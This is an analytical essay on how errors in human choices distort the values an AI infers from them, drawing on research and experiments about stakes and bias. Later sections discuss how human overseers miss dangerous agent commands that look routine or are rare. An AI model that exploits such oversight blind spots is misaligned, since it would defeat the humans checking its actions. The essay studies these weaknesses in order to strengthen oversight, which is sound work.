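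The same error affects yes-or-no decisions. At a price of $45, the programmer should refuse, since the keyboard is worth $5 less to them. If β is 0.2 per dollar, the logit rule predicts that without the anchor they will buy it 27% of the time. After the anchor, they act as if it were worth $5 more than the price and buy it 73% of the time. An agent that assumes the logit rule will conclude that they gain $5 from a purchase that leaves them $5 worse off.

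A careful agent might vary the number it mentions and find that each extra dollar raises the programmer's answer by 25 cents. Pure noise can't explain that, but two other theories can. Either the keyboard is worth $40 to the programmer and their answers are biased, or they really do value keyboards more after hearing larger numbers. We dismiss the second theory because a social security number has nothing to do with keyboards. If the agent were selling umbrellas and the number were the chance of rain, the data would show the same pattern, and we would consider it a sensible preference.

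### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, however bizarre, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

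An AI that assumed nothing about the planner would therefore have no basis for choosing what to do. Whatever it did, its shortfall under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI can predict their behaviour perfectly.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest theory. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the theory out, and find that several absurd theories do very well by this standard:

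- The programmer wants nothing at all, and just has these habits.
- The programmer is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
- The programmer hates everything they do, and always picks what they hate most.

Any correct theory must reproduce the programmer's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd theory is that description plus a few lines of code, so it is about as short as a theory can be. A realistic theory would also have to specify how strongly anchors affect this person, why they affect some purchases more than others, and similar details for every other bias.

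The true theory also has a mirror image, in which the programmer has the opposite values and always acts against them. In the logit rule, this means reversing the sign of β and of every value, which leaves their product, and so the predicted behavior, unchanged. The mirror theory is barely more complex than the true one, since it only adds a couple of minus signs. A programmer who refuses to delete customers' data may care about the customers, or may want to destroy the data and consistently act against that desire.

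Mindermann and Armstrong prove the claims about the absurd theories and the mirror image, assuming a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the realistic theory is longer than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that judging someone's rationality takes information that isn't in the person's behaviour. Such judgments differ between cultures, for example, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice between gambles is rational after hearing an argument.

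People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about which values are likely and what counts as rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The logit rule with a positive β is one such assumption. It excludes the mirror image, but it also excludes anchoring, so an agent that uses it has to treat the $50 as real. An AI has to make some assumption of this kind, so we need to know how much harm a wrong one does.

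### When the AI knows the bias, and when it doesn't

Measuring that harm requires knowing people's true values, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people in 20 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and two possible actions in each state. Each person had one of 64 sets of values. Some were fully rational, and others were noisily rational, short-sighted, too optimistic, too sure of their control over chance events, or biased in one of several other ways. A program used sequences of up to 30 actions to calculate how likely each set of values was.

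When the program had a correct model of a person's bias, including its strength, it often learned more from biased people than from rational ones. With enough data and a bias of the right strength, this was true of every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

A perfectly rational programmer refuses a command whether it does 1 unit of harm or 10, so their refusals don't reveal how much harm it does. A noisily rational programmer with β = 1 refuses the first command 73% of the time and the second almost always, so their error rate shows how bad each one is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a noisily rational person's choice probabilities fully reveal their values, even though a rational person's behaviour would reveal nothing about them.

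They found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the program had to work out which of four sets of values a driver had. The driver wanted to merge into a lane between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their values were, but those who planned only three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The program typically gave a three-step driver's true values a probability of about 50%, but it gave a seven-step driver's true values 25%, which is no better than guessing.

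The program inferred people's values much worse when it assumed the wrong model of human error. For example, a very short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes the logit rule will infer that the distant reward can't be much better. When the program used the logit rule with β = 10 for biased people, its inferences were worse than the initial guess it had before observing their behaviour.

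The program's model of the person didn't have to be exact. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often beat the logit rule. So did a model that represented short-sightedness as heavy discounting of the future when the person actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps.

These simulations show how much information a good model could extract, but each simulated person had just one bias, and the researchers could give the program the exact formula for that bias. Real people have many biases at once, and psychologists have precise formulas for only some of them.

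### Fitting the noise level

An AI that doesn't know someone's biases can at least estimate how noisy their choices are. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this helps in their grid navigation game. They compared a program that assumed β = 1, one that first estimated β from 20 practice responses based on known values, and one that had the correct model of the person. Each program then tried to infer unknown values from five new responses.

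When simulated people followed the logit rule, the program with the fitted β did about as well as the one with the correct model. When the people were very noisy, the fitted program did much better than the one that assumed β = 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

A calculation shows why. Suppose the programmer's true β is 1 and they are choosing between options with a gap of 3, so that they make one mistake for every 20 correct choices. An AI that assumes β = 5 expects a mistake only once in 3.3 million choices. When it sees one, it becomes far more inclined to believe that the options are equally good, since a mistake would then be as likely as a correct choice. One mistake outweighs 20 correct choices as evidence for this, so the AI ends up slightly preferring the theory that the programmer doesn't care. (An error floor limits this damage, as it does in Christiano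 and colleagues' reward model.)

Underestimating β mostly leaves the AI less certain than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person makes no mistakes, the person's true values are among the best-fitting ones whatever β the AI assumes.

A fitted β also helped with some biases that aren't noise. It improved the inference for people who were short-sighted and people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but the program with the correct model often did much better.

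Fitting β didn't help with optimism. Optimists overestimate the chance of outcomes they want, so their mistakes depend on their values. The best-fitting β varied with those values, and for extreme optimists no combination of β and values reproduced the behaviour well.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of values. The researchers made the demonstration controls slippery so that people would make more mistakes. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people got almost entirely right anyway.

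Seven is a small sample, but one person is unlikely to be equally reliable at every kind of feedback. A company that measures its overseers' β on pairs of chatbot answers shouldn't use that number to interpret their decisions to stop an agent. It would also struggle to copy the experiment's practice stage. People can easily pretend to prefer blue squares to red ones, but they would find it much harder to care about an imaginary catastrophe exactly as much as the experimenter specifies.

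### How far a small mistake can spread

No model of human error will be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong model can lead an AI to infer values that are either slightly wrong or disastrously wrong.

In the worst case that Hong and colleagues describe, the AI's model of the person is nearly perfect on average, but the person is biased towards exactly the actions that the AI happens to observe. Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the AI sees a single setting, of 1. The person prefers low settings but has an odd attraction to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that it barely affects the model's average accuracy, yet the AI concludes that the person loves high settings. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a bias for any assumed model and any data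 set, provided that the actions vary continuously. They consider it unlikely to arise by accident, because it has to match the data so exactly.

They then give a condition under which the damage stays in proportion to the mistake. Averaged over the data that the AI might see,

squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

Here the model's error is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person faces. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood of the person's choices peaks as we vary their assumed values. The condition is that c is greater than zero for both the person and the AI's model of them. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as some value increases, it can't become attractive again as that value increases further.

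Many biases satisfy this condition, but a sensible person can violate it. In one of the paper's examples, someone on a three-by-three grid should go up if a certain reward is worth less than 4 or more than 6, and in another direction for values in between.

The bound is also weakest for the choices where overseers matter most, which are those where the gap in value between the options could be large. For a choice between two options under the logit rule with β = 1, c is about 0.2 if we know that the gap is at most 1. If the gap could be as large as 10, c falls to about 0.00005, and the bound on the squared error becomes more than 4,000 times looser. Under this rule, people almost never make a mistake when the gap is 9 or 10, so they choose in nearly the same way in both cases. A tiny error in the AI's model of them can therefore look like a large difference in what they value.

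Hong and colleagues tested the bound with simulated people in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some misunderstood the physics, and some were still learning to play. In every case, when the model of the person had small errors, so did the inferred values.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an AI that assumed nearly perfect play made a poor estimate of where they were trying to land. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers gradually replaced this assumption with the program trained on real players.

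That is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also assumed that an AI with a perfect model of the person could identify that person's values, which sets aside the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong raised. They measured the error in the inferred values rather than the harm an AI would do by acting on them, and they acknowledge that in some environments a small disagreement about values has large consequences.

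Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred values exceeds a given limit, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, because they found that errors were small on average, for fairly natural biases and simple values. A designer can reasonably rely on that average for a film recommender, but much less so for an AI that will use the inferred values to decide which commands are safe to run without asking.

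### Better models and the data they need

The logit rule treats every choice as independent, so an AI that already knows the programmer's values learns nothing from twenty careless approvals in a row about whether the twenty-first will be careless too. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan address this weakness by applying the rule to whole policies, or ways of behaving, instead of single actions. In their model, a person adopts a policy with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected total reward and then sticks to it, so an observer can learn the person's habits by watching them.

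Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players make and deliver soup. The players' goal was known, and the task was to predict each player's next action in three kitchens. The ordinary logit rule did no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as a program trained to imitate human players, although its only human data came from the game itself, which lasted less than three minutes.

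The change matters for oversight too. Suppose that one command in 1,000 deletes data, that each approved deletion does 7 units of harm, and that the programmer either approves everything or catches every deletion. Over 100 commands, approving everything does 0.7 units of harm on average. If the programmer chooses between these two habits with β = 1, they have a one in three chance of approving everything. If we instead apply the same β to each command separately, they approve only one in 1,100 deletions.

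So the model can represent habitual carelessness, but it requires a simulation of the environment, a lot of computation and a known reward. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that it should also improve reward inference, but they leave that for future work.

β can also vary with the situation, since people find some decisions harder than others. Lerner (2024) works out the mathematics in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. Because β and value still appear only as a product, an AI that observes only the programmer can't tell whether they don't care about databases or find database commands hard to judge. In principle, it can separate the two by observing several people who share a goal but struggle with different situations. Lerner recovered the right numbers from simulated agents in a small grid, but didn't run the main experiments.

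Ignoring the variation can put values in the wrong order. Suppose plan A is better than plan B, and B is better than plan C, but raters rarely notice the safety feature that makes A best. They choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the standard Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins only 55%.

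*Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives a similar example and distinguishes small differences from hidden ones. People's choices are close to 50–50 in both cases, but a hidden difference may be the most important thing about the options. The paper found signs of this kind of inconsistency in people's votes between chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. The votes contained loops, as in rock, paper, scissors, that were too strong to be due to chance and that no single scale of value could reproduce.

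Data on how people decide can help. In a separate set of judgments about what people saw, their response times revealed something about the size of the difference that a single choice did not, and their gaze showed which way they were leaning. But some of the information is missing, and the same paper shows that halving β quadruples the number of answers an AI needs to learn which option is better.

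People also change how they make choices over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several well-known corrections for human error assume they don't. The same programmer may need to be modeled differently in their first week with an agent and after 5,000 approvals.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, May 2026) lowers β for less trustworthy comparisons. It identifies them by using a language model to estimate, from the question and the person's answer, the probability that the answer reflects a cognitive bias. If three biased answers each get a weight of 0.1 and one sound answer gets 0.9, the sound answer outweighs the other three combined.

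Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to expose biases such as anchoring. They simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained on these answers with a fixed β chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time. Trained with the variable β, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

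The contrast with a fixed β is less impressive than it looks, since any learner that trusts answers when 75% of them are wrong will learn the wrong thing. The improvement over the untrained model is more informative, and it depended heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was close to guessing, accuracy hardly changed.

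The method's normative assumptions come from labelled examples and from the judge. The researchers used 20 examples of each type of bias to correct the judge where its judgments were reversed, and otherwise relied on its own idea of what a biased answer looks like. This works well for questions with agreed answers, but for questions of value it means one AI decides which human preferences another AI should discount. Horter and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism.

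Finally, we could drop the theory and train a model directly on large amounts of human behaviour. The imitation model in the Overcooked tests was trained this way, and it predicted people about as well as any other model tested. But Laidlaw and Dragan warn that such models need a lot of data from the setting where they are used and may not work in others. This is a problem for rare, serious decisions, which produce very little data.

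An imitation program also does not represent values separately. If it learns that programmers approve 86% of dangerous commands of a certain kind, it will predict that rate accurately without any indication of whether the approvals are mistakes. Researchers have tried to train a planner and a reward function together, using people's behaviour on many similar tasks, but according to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of people's biases.

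### The price of a richer model

Each of these models can describe people whom the plain logit rule can't. But a model that allows for more kinds of error also gives an AI more ways to explain the same choice. Suppose the programmer approves a certain kind of command 73% of the time.

| What the AI assumes | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Logit rule, β = 1 | Approving is better by 1 unit |
| Logit rule, β positive but unknown | Approving is better by some amount |
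| Logit rule with an unknown leaning towards one answer | Approving may be better or worse |
| Any planner at all | Nothing about the programmer's values |

An AI draws the most precise conclusion about people's values when it makes the most restrictive assumption about their errors, but that conclusion may well be wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers didn't refuse the dangerous command. An AI that assumed the logit rule with β = 1 would infer that the testers valued letting the command run by about 1.9 units more than stopping it. An AI that allowed for a habit of approving would avoid this mistake, but it couldn't work out from the approvals how bad the testers thought the command was.

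Some ambiguity remains even if the AI has exactly the right model of error. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines rewards only up to a certain kind of adjustment. A simple example is giving someone a bonus for entering a room and taking it back when they leave. If the start and end of their journey are fixed, the net bonus is the same on every route, so it gives them no reason to behave differently.

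The ambiguity grows quickly when beliefs are also unknown. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a standard model of someone who makes a series of decisions. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, the person's behaviour gives us ten numbers, but there are 211 unknowns to infer, covering their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to and how much they discount the future.

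They also point out that we can fit any behaviour perfectly by defining the reward of each action as the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This is much like the absurd theory that the programmer wants to do exactly what they do. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that an AI has found the right values, and the AI's predictions may fail as soon as the situation changes.

Rawat and Rust suggest narrowing the possibilities with experiments that show how people's behaviour changes in different environments. Some predictions are the same under every set of values that fits the data, so an AI can rely on them without knowing which set is right.

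To study our programmer's errors, a company could plant harmless copies of dangerous commands among the real ones. Because the company knows what each planted command would do, it could learn something about the programmer's noise, habits and biases from their answers. It could then use this to interpret their other decisions, as long as the programmer makes the same kinds of mistakes when the danger is real.

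## Do people err less when more is at stake?

Planted commands can show how overseers handle real danger only if people choose in much the same way whether or not anything is at stake. A programmer who approves a harmless copy of a dangerous command might check the real command more carefully. The logit rule with a constant β predicts that people will choose enormously better when the danger is real, because it treats two different changes as the same.

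Sometimes raising the stakes makes the better option easier to recognize. Almost anyone can see that wiping the customer database is worse than wiping a scratch folder. *Payoff scaling*, by contrast, multiplies every consequence of a decision by the same factor and leaves the decision as hard as before. Suppose the agent proposes a forty-line script with a mistake on line 31 that deletes the wrong records. If the company has 10,000 customers instead of 100, the mistake does a hundred times as much harm but is no easier to find.

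In the logit rule, both changes make d larger. Multiplying every payoff by 100 raises the odds of a correct decision to the hundredth power. A programmer who catches the mistake three times in four has odds of 3 to 1. With payoffs 100 times as large, the odds would be 3^100 (a 48-digit number) to 1.

There is good evidence that people err less when one option is clearly better. Chess players, for instance, turn a winning position into a draw more often than into a loss. To test payoff scaling, we need people to face the same problem for more money. In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, students choosing between gambles did not become more decisive as the sums grew, but the sums were modest and neither choice was strictly a mistake.

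### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes a hundredfold on questions with correct answers. They ran the experiment with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer a very large reward. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, and then two of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, assigned at random by session. The larger bonus was more than the median student earned in a month, which was about $120.

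The questions tested four well-known biases:

- **Trick questions.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much is the ball? (The answer is 5, but most people first think of 10.)
- **Probability.** In a screening programme, 1% of women have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? (About 8%. People usually guess much higher.)
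- **Checking a rule.** Four cards have a number on one side and a colour on the other, and they show 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones would you turn over to check that every even number has green on its back? (The 8 and the brown card.)
- **Anchoring.** Students first generated an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth. They then estimated something unrelated, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

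The probability and card questions also had easier versions. The easier probability question gave the probabilities as numbers of women, with a diagram. The easier card question asked which customers in a bar the student would need to check to make sure nobody under 18 was drinking alcohol.

| Question | Wrong answers for $1.30 | Wrong answers for $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 62% | 52% |
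| Probability, as percentages | 89% | 92% |
| Probability, as numbers of women | 75% | 68% |
| Card rule, numbers and colours | 81% | 86% |
| Card rule, in a bar | 41% | 38% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was larger than chance would usually produce. In the anchoring task, each extra point in the arbitrary number raised the students' estimates by about half a point, whichever bonus they could earn.

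The students spent 39% longer on each question when the bonus was $130, although $1.30 made no difference compared with no bonus. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain in accuracy of more than about 4 percentage points on the two abstract questions. On the easier versions, gains of up to 14 or 18 points remain possible.

The bar question allows sixteen selections from four cards, and only one earned the bonus. If β were constant, a student who got this right 59% of the time for $1.30 would practically never get it wrong for $130. To match the actual error rates, β has to fall by a factor of about 96 when the payoff rises by a factor of 100. The students behaved almost exactly like an overseer with a fixed capacity for information, whose error rate doesn't depend on the stakes.

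Across all the bonuses, people gave the tempting wrong answer to the trick questions about half the time and the right answer only 39% of the time. This is another problem for the rule, because noise alone can't explain why a wrong answer was more common than the right one. Much of the error must be bias.

These results surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues told 68 people, mostly researchers in experimental economics, how students had done without a bonus and asked them to predict how students would do with one. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They were right that the biases would survive, but they overestimated the effect of money on every task. If people who study incentives make this mistake, the designers of an approval system could easily make it too.

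Among students with the same bonus, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem", which people can't easily find by trying harder. The students were also fairly sure of their answers, which gave them little reason to check them. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence at 6.2 for the card questions, and a larger bonus hardly changed their confidence on any task.

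The experiment is limited as evidence about oversight because the students made little extra effort, even with a month's income at stake. They spent only 72 seconds longer on each question, and nobody used all of the 100 minutes available. This extra effort achieved very little, but we don't know what an hour's work would have achieved. An overseer who is worried about a command can also do things that the students couldn't, such as trying it on a copy of the database or asking a colleague.

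### Can a large reward make people worse?

Some experiments suggest that very high stakes make people perform worse. *Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) reports one with 87 residents of a rural town in India. Each person played six games that tested memory, dexterity or problem-solving. In one they fitted nine metal quarter-circles into a frame, and in another they repeated a sequence of coloured lights. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. At the time, the average person in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month.

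Players with the smallest prizes reached the highest performance level in 26% of their games, those with the middle prizes in 22%, and those with the largest prizes in 6%. In the quarter-circle puzzle, a quarter of the people playing for 4 rupees reached the highest level, and nobody playing for 400 rupees did.

High rewards reduced performance in the memory games about as much as in the others, though the researchers had expected them to interfere with motor skills and creativity but not with concentration. Performance may fall because the reward itself is distracting, or because people under pressure start to think consciously about things they normally do automatically.

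The prizes made no reliable difference, however, to how well people threw balls at a target. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave 24 MIT students two tasks, with a maximum reward of $30 or $300 for each. In one, students looked at tables of twelve numbers and found the two that added up to 10. In the other, they pressed two keys alternately for four minutes. The larger reward made them worse at adding but better at pressing keys, which takes effort but very little thought.

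Pressure also came from being watched. In a third experiment, 39 students in Chicago solved anagrams in sets of three. They solved 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 when they had to stand up and work in front of the group, although the pay was the same.

These samples were small, with about 29 players at each prize level in India. Earnings were clearly lower at the largest prize than at the other two taken together in only three of the six games.

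The closest thing to a replication is Macera (2025), *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, which gave the same adding task to a much larger group, 293 students at three universities in Chile. Each student did the task for a modest reward and for one ten times as large, in random order. The larger reward could reach about $300, a month's pay for a research assistant.

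| Group | Correct tables, low reward | Correct tables, high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Volunteers for a study of mathematical skills | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary volunteers who could practise first | 6.3 | 6.8 |

The average drop among ordinary volunteers was small enough to be due to chance, but individuals differed widely. Half did worse for the higher reward and 40% did better. Practice and self-selection each reduced the share who did worse to about a third, and both groups improved on average.

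Large rewards seem to harm some people's performance at some tasks, but not to do so as a general rule. The practice result is encouraging because Macera randomly assigned people to practise. The volunteers for the mathematical study chose themselves, so they may have differed from the others in many ways. Even in the groups that improved, a tenfold increase in the reward added less than one correct table in four minutes.

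Practice also has to resemble the decision that matters. Approving 5,000 harmless commands gives an overseer little practice at recognizing a harmful one.

### A game show with a known best move

Laboratory experiments leave open whether people would do better if they had real experience of a problem and more at stake. The American game show *The Price Is Right* comes close to testing this. In one part of the show, three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. After seeing the result, each contestant can stop or spin again and add the two numbers. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches the final, where the prizes include cars and holidays.

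*High-stakes failures of backward induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) analyses 10,071 of these games, broadcast between 1979 and 2021. The average value of the prize package in the final rose from about $8,000 to $29,000 over this period.

Contestants can find the best strategy by *backward induction*, which means working out what the last player will do, then the player before, and so on back to their own turn. The first contestant should stop on 70 or more and otherwise spin again. The second, if already ahead of the first, should stop on 60 or more.

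Excluding trivial decisions, the first contestant made the best choice 93% of the time and the second 96% of the time. Most of these choices were easy. For example, a contestant who spins a 10 should clearly spin again. In closer cases, the first contestant chose correctly 73% of the time and the second 80%. Errors became rarer as one option became clearly better, as the logit rule predicts.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues then fitted a logit model in which contestants make noisy choices and expect their opponents to do the same. The model described the second contestants' choices well, but first contestants with 60, 65 or 70 spun again about 25 to 30 percentage points less often than it predicted. They almost never made the opposite mistake of spinning when they should have stopped.

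First contestants may have stopped early because many of them thought only about the next player. A score of 65 looks good enough against one opponent, but there are two. The model closely fitted both contestants' choices when it assumed that people looked only one step ahead in about 41% of decisions. A weaker explanation is that people would rather lose to an opponent's lucky spin than knock themselves out. Adding this preference to the model improved the predictions for first contestants but made them worse for second contestants, who would have had the same reason to stop early and mostly didn't.

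The researchers acknowledge that other mistakes could produce a similar pattern. For example, the first contestants might underestimate how well their opponents play. Either way, the mistake is systematic, and in recent seasons stopping on 60 cost the first contestant about $1,200 on average.

The fitted noise level also shows why we can't carry β from one scale of payoffs to another. In the basic logit model, β is about 1.4 per thousand dollars, which gives an error rate of 16% for a mistake that costs $1,200. If we applied the same β to small sums, a contestant offered a dollar or nothing would choose nothing 49.97% of the time. (Taking a dollar is also a much easier decision, so the size of the sums doesn't account for the whole discrepancy.)

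Contestants did improve over the decades. The estimated share of decisions in which they looked only one step ahead fell from 65% in the period up to 1993 to 18% after 2015. Larger prizes can't explain much of this, because the value of the prize packages grew only slightly faster than inflation. More likely, contestants learned by watching old episodes and discussing strategy online.

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded which information people looked at while bargaining on a computer, and found that most looked only a little way ahead. After a short lesson, however, people quickly learned to reason backwards from the end. The lesson seems to have improved their reasoning in a way that the chance of winning a car didn't for many contestants.

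The contestants may have been sensible not to prepare, since only six of the several hundred people in the audience get to spin the wheel, and few of those six face a close decision. But once a contestant is at the wheel, it is too late to study the strategy. Our programmer is in a similar position if dangerous commands are rare. Spending an afternoon learning how a particular kind of deletion can go wrong hardly seems worthwhile before the agent proposes one.

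### Where higher stakes help

Some evidence does support the logit rule. *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (Vernon Smith and James Walker, 1993) reviewed experiments with different levels of pay. It found that higher rewards tended to bring people's decisions closer to what theories of rational choice predict, and to reduce the scatter around the prediction. Smith and Walker's explanation was that thinking takes effort, and people put in more effort when the reward is higher. If this were the only effect of higher stakes, error rates would fall as payoffs grew.

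Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reached a more mixed conclusion six years later, in a review of 74 studies called *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, though it often made performance less variable. It helped with tasks where people do better if they try harder, such as recalling items from memory, solving easy problems and doing clerical work. It had less effect on biases, and Enke and colleagues quote the review's finding that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives".

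Camerer and Hogarth compare thinking to production, with effort as the labour and knowledge as the capital. A bonus can make people try harder straight away, but it can't immediately give them knowledge they lack. This helps to reconcile the two reviews, since higher stakes can reduce noise and still leave the biases.

The rule's best defence, rational inattention, depends on people putting their effort where it is most useful. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested this with millions of moves from fast games on Lichess. A player who thinks for another second may find a better move, but has one second less for the rest of the game. If players allocate their attention well, an extra second should help them as much on the current move as it would later in the game.

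To measure the gain, Howard compared moves by the same player at the same stage of different games. The positions were about equally good, but one game had a longer time limit, so the player usually thought for longer. Howard then estimated how much the better moves raised the player's chance of winning and how much the extra seconds used lowered it.

Howard could find no error in how the strongest players allocated their time. The weakest players thought for too long in fast games. In the fastest of these, thinking for another second did them three to six times as much harm as good. They adjusted to the clock, but not enough. Howard also found that players in general thought for too long when they were running out of time.

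In one-minute games, Lichess beeps when a player has ten seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. Since players had been spending too long on each move, the faster play probably improved their chances of winning, although Howard can't rule out that some sped up too much.

These results support rational inattention as a description of skilled people who know their task well. (Stronger players also play more, so we can't tell whether talent or experience makes the difference.) But allocating thinking time well doesn't by itself make serious mistakes rare, because a player whose total time is fixed can't think longer about every move.

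Higher stakes do help when they apply to only some decisions. A programmer with an hour to review forty commands could spend ten minutes on a worrying one and 77 seconds on each of the others, instead of 90 seconds on each. This is a good reason to expect better decisions about commands that look dangerous, but a dangerous command that looks routine will get only 77 seconds.

### Trying harder and knowing more

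An overseer can also make fewer grave mistakes by refusing more often. Unlike the students in Nairobi, who had to find the right answer, a programmer who is unsure can usually say no and lose a minute. Although higher stakes hardly reduced the biases in this experiment, Enke and colleagues point out that raising the stakes often changes how people gamble and bargain. A frightened programmer may well become more cautious without getting any better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

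Suppose the programmer's impression of a command's danger varies by about one point around a typical value of 0 for harmless commands and 2 for dangerous ones. If the programmer refuses anything above 1, they approve 16% of dangerous commands and refuse 16% of harmless ones. If fear makes them refuse anything above 0, they approve only 2.3% of dangerous commands but refuse half of harmless ones. The lower threshold could be better when a dangerous command would do great harm and refusing a harmless one would do little. But the programmer would have to know that the stakes are high, and a company may not tolerate so many refusals for long.

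Getting better at telling commands apart is harder, and whether higher stakes help depends on what the programmer lacks. A little more effort exposes the mistake in the bat-and-ball question, because anyone who checks the tempting answer will find that a ball for 10 and a bat for 110 cost 120 together. But more effort may not help someone who doesn't know how to combine the probabilities in the cancer question, since they can check their arithmetic repeatedly and still be wrong.

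Our programmer may miss a problem through lack of effort, even when they know what to look for. They may have skipped the line that names the server, or skimmed a long list of files. A warning that the command affects live data could help a lot here. It might help less if they lack understanding, such as when they read every line but don't realise that deleting one record automatically deletes others linked to it. The warning might make them reread the script, but they could still approve it.

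Most overseers will have both problems, so we have reason to expect an error floor. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of dangerous command. The programmer understands nine of them and follows the logit rule with β = 1 on those, but can only guess on the tenth.

| Value gap d | Errors if they understand 90% | Errors if they understand 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
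| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.5% |

Raising the gap from 1 to 10 removes nearly all the errors caused by noise, and raising it further doesn't help. The remaining 5% error rate happens to equal the minimum that Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model. If the programmer were confidently wrong about the tenth kind instead of guessing, the remaining error rate would be 10%. More knowledge makes little difference when the gap is small, but it cuts the rate of serious mistakes by a factor of ten.

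A company could find out which problem it has by offering overseers a large bonus for catching planted commands. If they catch many more, they weren't looking hard enough before, and clearer warnings or a lighter workload should help. If they take longer over each command and still miss nearly as many, the company would do better to train them or show them what a command would do before they approve it.

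## Do people miss dangerous cases because they are rare?

Even a well-trained overseer who is trying hard may miss a dangerous command if nearly everything else they review is harmless. Researchers call the share of cases that are dangerous the *prevalence*. The logit rule does not include prevalence. With a constant β, the chance of approving a deletion depends on how much harm the deletion does, and is the same whether or not the last thousand commands were harmless.

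### Sensitivity and threshold

*Signal detection theory* separates two causes of error that β combines. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The *threshold* is how dangerous a case must look before the reviewer raises the alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring AI systems in these terms.

The programmer's impressions of danger average 0 for harmless commands and 2 for dangerous ones, and vary by about one point. Their sensitivity is the distance between the averages divided by the typical variation, which is 2. Their best threshold is 1 when half of all commands are dangerous and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

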